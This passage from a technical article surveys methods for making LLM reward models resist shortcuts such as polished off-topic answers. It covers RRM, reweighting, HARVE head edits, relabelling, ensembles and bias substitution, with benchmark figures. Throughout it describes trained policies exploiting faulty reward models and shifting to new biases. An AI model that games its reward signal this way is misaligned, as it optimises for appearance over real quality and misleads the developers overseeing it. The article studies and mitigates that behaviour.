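Most of the extra examples added little to training. Liu and colleagues scored half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its predicted probability differed from the assigned label by at least 0.2. The final training set had 2.4 million examples, including the original 700,000. The ordinary model was therefore already within 0.2 of the assigned label on about two-thirds of the extra examples it scored.

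They tested the result on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Its Chat Hard section includes 419 LLMBar pairs, and in 226 of them one answer responds to a similar but different instruction.

| RewardBench section | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Chat Hard | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

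Liu and colleagues suggest that the Reasoning score failed to improve because irrelevant features matter less in mathematics and code. That may explain why the score did not rise, but not why it fell by four points. In later tests reported in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, RRM raised a 9-billion-parameter model's Reasoning score from 82.9% to 91.4% but lowered its Safety score from 89.7% to 81.0%. These tests used different training data and a different type of reward model, so the trade-off seems to depend on the setup.

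The labelling rule may contribute to the Safety problem. If a prompt asks for dangerous instructions, a rejected response that complies still counts as written for that prompt, so RRM would label it better than a refusal borrowed from another prompt, even if that refusal would have been a good reply. Neither study tested this explanation.

In the planted-phrase test described earlier, Liu and colleagues added the stock opening to between 5% and 50% of the candidates, and RRM selected those candidates less often than the ordinary model did. This supports the claim that RRM reduces preferences that don't depend on the prompt, but every candidate answered the right prompt, so the test didn't measure whether RRM rejects off-topic responses.

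RRM also produced better policies by general measures. A policy trained with DPO on RRM's judgments had a length-controlled win rate of 52.5% against GPT-4, compared with 33.5% for a policy trained with the ordinary reward model, and its responses were 29% shorter. Leaving out the ties lowered the win rate by less than a point, so most of the gain in win rate came from the mismatched pairs.

### Whether random mismatches teach the harder distinction

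Randomly mismatched prompts and responses do little to teach a reward model the difference between two similar questions, such as how to clean a shirt and how to dye one, because it can reject most of the mismatches by subject alone.

They do seem to help on such questions, though. Besides the original study and *Causal Decomposition*, two other groups compared RRM with ordinary training. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, used three base models, each with two types of reward model, and Mao and colleagues used two base models. Chat Hard accuracy rose in all 11 comparisons across the four studies, by 2 to 14 points.

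This doesn't prove that the reward models learned to judge relevance more precisely. LLMBar's off-topic answers tend to be more polished, so a model that merely gave less weight to polish would also do better. Chat Hard also contains on-topic answers with other faults, and these studies report a single score for all of Chat Hard. Even in the original study, RRM got about a third of Chat Hard wrong.

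Training pairs that set an answer to the prompt against an answer to a similar prompt, like those in OffsetBias and the contrast instructions, directly address the distinction between the two. A developer could also change RRM to borrow responses from the most similar prompts in the data. This would cause more labelling errors, because some borrowed responses would also fit the original prompt and the rule would still mark them as worse.

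### Reducing the weight of shortcuts

Mao and colleagues change which pairs the model learns from at each step, without altering the data. For every pair in a batch, they estimate the prompt-free gap, which is the part of the chosen response's lead over the rejected one that would remain under other prompts. They divide the pairs into two groups and train only on the group with smaller gaps, which includes pairs where the prompt-free preference favours the rejected response. The other pairs return to the pool and can be considered again a limited number of times.

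If the model has begun to favour longer responses, this procedure prioritises pairs in which the shorter response won. On the length-biased SHP data described earlier, it raised a small model's average RewardBench score from 50.6% to 55.8%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way on 300,000 ordinary pairs averaged 82%, compared with 77% for RRM and 72% for ordinary training. The Chat Hard score rose from 50% to 59%.

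In the toy model, the method mainly lowers $b$, the weight on polish, which makes it harder for a polished off-topic response to win. Because the method adds no off-topic responses, $a$ still depends on the pretrained model and whatever small differences in relevance the pairs contain. The extra work is scoring each pair under several prompts.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) detects shortcuts by editing the chosen response instead of changing the prompt. Simple rules neutralise the response's formatting, verbosity or stock phrases, and the current reward model scores the edited version. The more the edit changes the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses, the less weight the original pair gets, to a minimum of 0.1. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where surface features are a poor guide to quality, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0%.

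Calculating the weights once before training lowered overall RM-Bench accuracy to 66.4%, compared with 69.0% for a model with no weighting. Recalculating them throughout training raised it to 73.1%. A pair that is harmless at the start can become a problem once the model has learned a shortcut, so cleaning the data only once may target the wrong pairs. These tests measured sensitivity to irrelevant features and did not isolate off-topic answers.

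Srivastava and colleagues use a language model to write new training pairs. The model first lists the qualities that should matter for a prompt, such as accuracy or relevance, which the paper calls causal rubrics. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these qualities, and the better version becomes the chosen response. To discourage shortcuts, Srivastava and colleagues also place pairs of answers under an unrelated question and label them as ties.

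Crome had a higher average RewardBench score than RRM in all six comparisons, with especially large gains on Safety. On Chat Hard, it beat RRM in three comparisons and lost in three. This may be because Crome doesn't train on RRM's simplest type of pair, in which a real answer to the prompt is preferred to a real answer to a different prompt. When Crome worsens an answer's relevance, the result is closer to grade 3, in which a response drifts from its topic. Crome also depends on the language model's criteria for quality, which may be biased.

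*Causal Decomposition* adds the Semantic Alignment Score, the error in predicting a prompt from its response, to reward-model training. With $s_c$ and $s_r$ as the errors for the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)+k(s_c-s_r)\big)$$

The plus sign in effect gives the trained reward a penalty proportional to the prediction error. A larger error means a worse match, so $s_c-s_r$ is negative when the chosen response matches the prompt better. This raises the loss, and the model has to widen the reward gap to compensate. For example, if the labels imply a gap of 1.0 and the added term is −0.5, the reward gap has to reach 1.5 to fit the labels.

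In the 9-billion-parameter model, the added term raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8% and Chat Hard accuracy from 63.4% to 68.9%. The paper's drift test compares a long on-topic version of a response with a long version that drifts off topic. The ordinary reward model scored the on-topic version higher 50.0% of the time, the same as guessing, and the model with the added term did so 64.2% of the time.

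This is useful evidence about grade 3 responses, although the drifting version still won more than a third of the time. The figures come from the helpfulness part of a small test set, about 100 responses, so they could easily be off by several points. In a best-of-8 test, the length-controlled win rate rose only slightly, from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the test did not measure drift in the selected responses.

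The added term also lowers Safety accuracy, because a proper refusal can be scored as an off-topic response. Even with the term switched off in the most extreme cases, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 88.2% in the larger model and from 83.2% to 79.1% in a smaller one.

### HARVE: editing the reward head

Liu and colleagues, who built RewardHackBench, also developed HARVE, a method that changes a finished reward model without retraining it. In a scalar reward model, the network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers $h$, and the final layer, called the reward head, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so $r=w\cdot h$. If a direction in the space of these lists separates faulty responses from good ones, editing $w$ can make the score less sensitive to that direction.

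HARVE has three steps:

1. Find training pairs in which the reward model prefers the faulty response.
2. For each type of fault, average the difference between the two lists of numbers, faulty minus good. Scale the result to length 1 to get a direction $v$.
3. Subtract the part of $w$ that lies along these directions. With a single direction, the new weights are $w-\alpha\,(w\cdot v)\,v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit.

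Suppose a reward head has a weight of 0.5 on relevance and 1 on polish, and that faulty responses have less relevance and more polish, so $v=(-0.6,\,0.8)$. Then $w\cdot v$ is 0.5, and an edit changes the weights to 0.8 and 0.6 with $\alpha=1$, or to 1.1 and 0.2 with $\alpha=2$. In the toy example, the polished reply about wine and teeth won by 1.5 points before the edit and loses by 0.7 after the stronger one.

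The edit's effect depends heavily on the direction used. If the faulty examples were more relevant as well as more polished, with $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$, the edit at $\alpha=1$ would reduce the weight on relevance from 0.5 to −0.16. HARVE took its directions from professional examples, mainly legal, with faults such as unsupported authority and missing caveats. It did not use off-topic pairs, so any effect on them was incidental.

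That side effect varied between reward models. Accuracy on RewardHackBench's 226 off-topic pairs rose for six of the eight models, for example from 52.2% to 69.0% for the smallest Skywork model and from 47.4% to 65.5% for RM-Mistral. It fell from 66.8% to 63.7% for the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 and from 92.0% to 91.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. Those falls amount to seven and two pairs, so they may be due to chance, but the two largest gains are too large to be chance.

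HARVE improved accuracy by an average of 21 points on the faults it did target, so directions taken from off-topic pairs might work better for relevance. The edit takes little compute, but it requires access to the model's internal values and examples of the fault. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy with an edited reward model, so it isn't known whether a policy would learn to get around the edit.

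### Relabelling, stopping early and combining reward models

A reward model learns from responses collected before policy training, but the policy can learn to write responses unlike any in that data. Relabelling partly corrects this. The developer samples responses from the current policy, asks people to compare them, retrains the reward model on those comparisons and resumes policy training.

The best time to label new pairs of responses is after a problem has begun to appear. If 0.1% of responses are off-topic, only about 20 of 10,000 random pairs will compare an off-topic response with an on-topic one. If the share grows to 29%, about 4,100 will. Choosing high-reward or unusual responses for labelling would find problems sooner than random sampling.

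Fresh labels are expensive, and they help only if the new labellers don't share the old bias. Using the faulty reward model to label the new responses would carry its bias into the new data. Zhang and colleagues labelled responses this way in their online DPO experiments, and each round added more formatting bias. Relabelling may also have to be repeated. When Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the exploitative patterns they had found, the policy moved to mostly different ones.

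Stopping training early takes fewer resources. In the same study's story-writing task, scores on the separate writing benchmark peaked partway through training, so an earlier checkpoint would have been better than the final one. The developer needs a measure independent of the reward model to find that peak, and the measure has to include relevance if it is to keep responses on topic. Stopping early also gives up later improvements on prompts where the reward was right.

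Sometimes there is no good point at which to stop reinforcement learning. In the Sudoku experiment by Pang and colleagues, the generator trained with reinforcement learning never came close to the performance of the one that only imitated good examples, so the best choice was not to train on the faulty reward at all.

Combining reward models helps when they make different mistakes. Suppose three models fit the same labels equally well but give relevance a weight of 0.5, 2 or 10. For the question about the shirt, the first scores the polished reply about teeth 1.5 points higher than the right reply, the second scores them equally, and the third scores the right reply 8 points higher. On average, the right reply scores 2.2 points higher. A more cautious developer could also subtract reward wherever the models' scores diverge.

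An ensemble of reward models protects against a weight that the data don't determine, but not against a fault that all the models learned from the data. Three models trained on the reversed laundry labels would all score the wrong answer higher. Models with the same pretrained base may also give relevance similar weights, so their agreement is less informative. In the RRM paper, Liu and colleagues cite two 2023 studies, one by Coste and colleagues and one by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that ensembles reduce reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles don't eliminate it.

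Each additional reward model takes more compute, because the developer has to train it and usually has to score every response with it. WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models into one model, avoids the extra scoring but not the extra training, so *Causal Decomposition* left it out of its comparisons.

### Direct preference optimisation does not escape the problem

DPO removes the separate reward model but keeps the preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss. It treats the policy itself as a reward model, with the implicit reward

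$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

In DPO, a response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely than it was under the reference policy. The loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. If both are on topic, the loss doesn't directly control how likely an off-topic response becomes. Wrong labels also affect DPO directly. Chowdhury and colleagues found that its performance dropped significantly when a high proportion of the labels were flipped.

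Ordinary DPO has fewer chances to find and amplify an error, because it learns from a fixed set of pairs and doesn't keep generating responses in search of higher reward. This fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose offline DPO policies picked up some formatting bias, but less than the others. When a reward model labels the pairs, as in the RRM experiments, DPO also learns that model's mistakes.

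### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) object to any remedy that removes one bias at a time. Irrelevant features tend to occur together, and each has some connection with quality, so if a developer stops rewarding one, training may favour another instead.

The reweighting formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a reference policy writes two kinds of off-topic response, each 0.1% of the time. Long passages about vineyards score 3 points higher than on-topic responses, and short, confident generic replies score 2 points higher. At $\beta=0.2$, the vineyard passages make up 99.3% of responses and the generic replies 0.7%. If the developer removes the vineyard passages' lead, the generic replies rise to 96%, although their score hasn't changed.

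Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated a milder version by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a Skywork reward model, the same one that scored 98.4% on Focus. They subtracted a penalty for length and compared the resulting policies:

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
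| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty worked as intended. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, but the policy became more confident and less accurate on open questions. The penalty caused these changes, since without it confidence and accuracy had stayed at the starting model's levels. This is probably because hedging makes answers longer and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. The study did not measure whether answers stayed on topic.

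Ordinary reward-model benchmarks can't detect when a correction replaces one bias with another. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by changing only the reference policy while keeping the benchmark, reward model, correction and true reward the same. The correction succeeds with one reference policy, shifts the trained policy to a different bias with another, and removes too much with a third, lowering true quality. The benchmark results are identical in all three cases because they don't depend on what the trained policy writes.

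They also prove that a developer can tell these outcomes apart by training policies with and without the correction and comparing their true quality and their other biases. None of the 30 published works on bias correction they surveyed reported all of this. Twelve did show that the corrected policy was better overall, so the survey doesn't imply that the corrections failed. Some may have reduced one bias, increased another and still been worth using.

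RRM, Crome and Mao and colleagues' method are a partial solution, because they act on preferences that don't depend on the prompt in general and don't need a list of shortcuts. Lamparth and colleagues argue that even correcting many biases at once may not be enough if nobody checks the trained policy. They recommend testing with at least two reference policies and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy. To catch the fault discussed here, the tests would also have to track the off-topic rate.

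The toy model suggests that raising the penalty for irrelevance is safer than removing shortcuts one by one, because the penalty lowers an off-topic response's score whichever shortcut it uses. But the penalty works only as well as the reward model measures relevance. If the reward model scores shared words or a repeated question as relevant, a larger weight on relevance will reward those.
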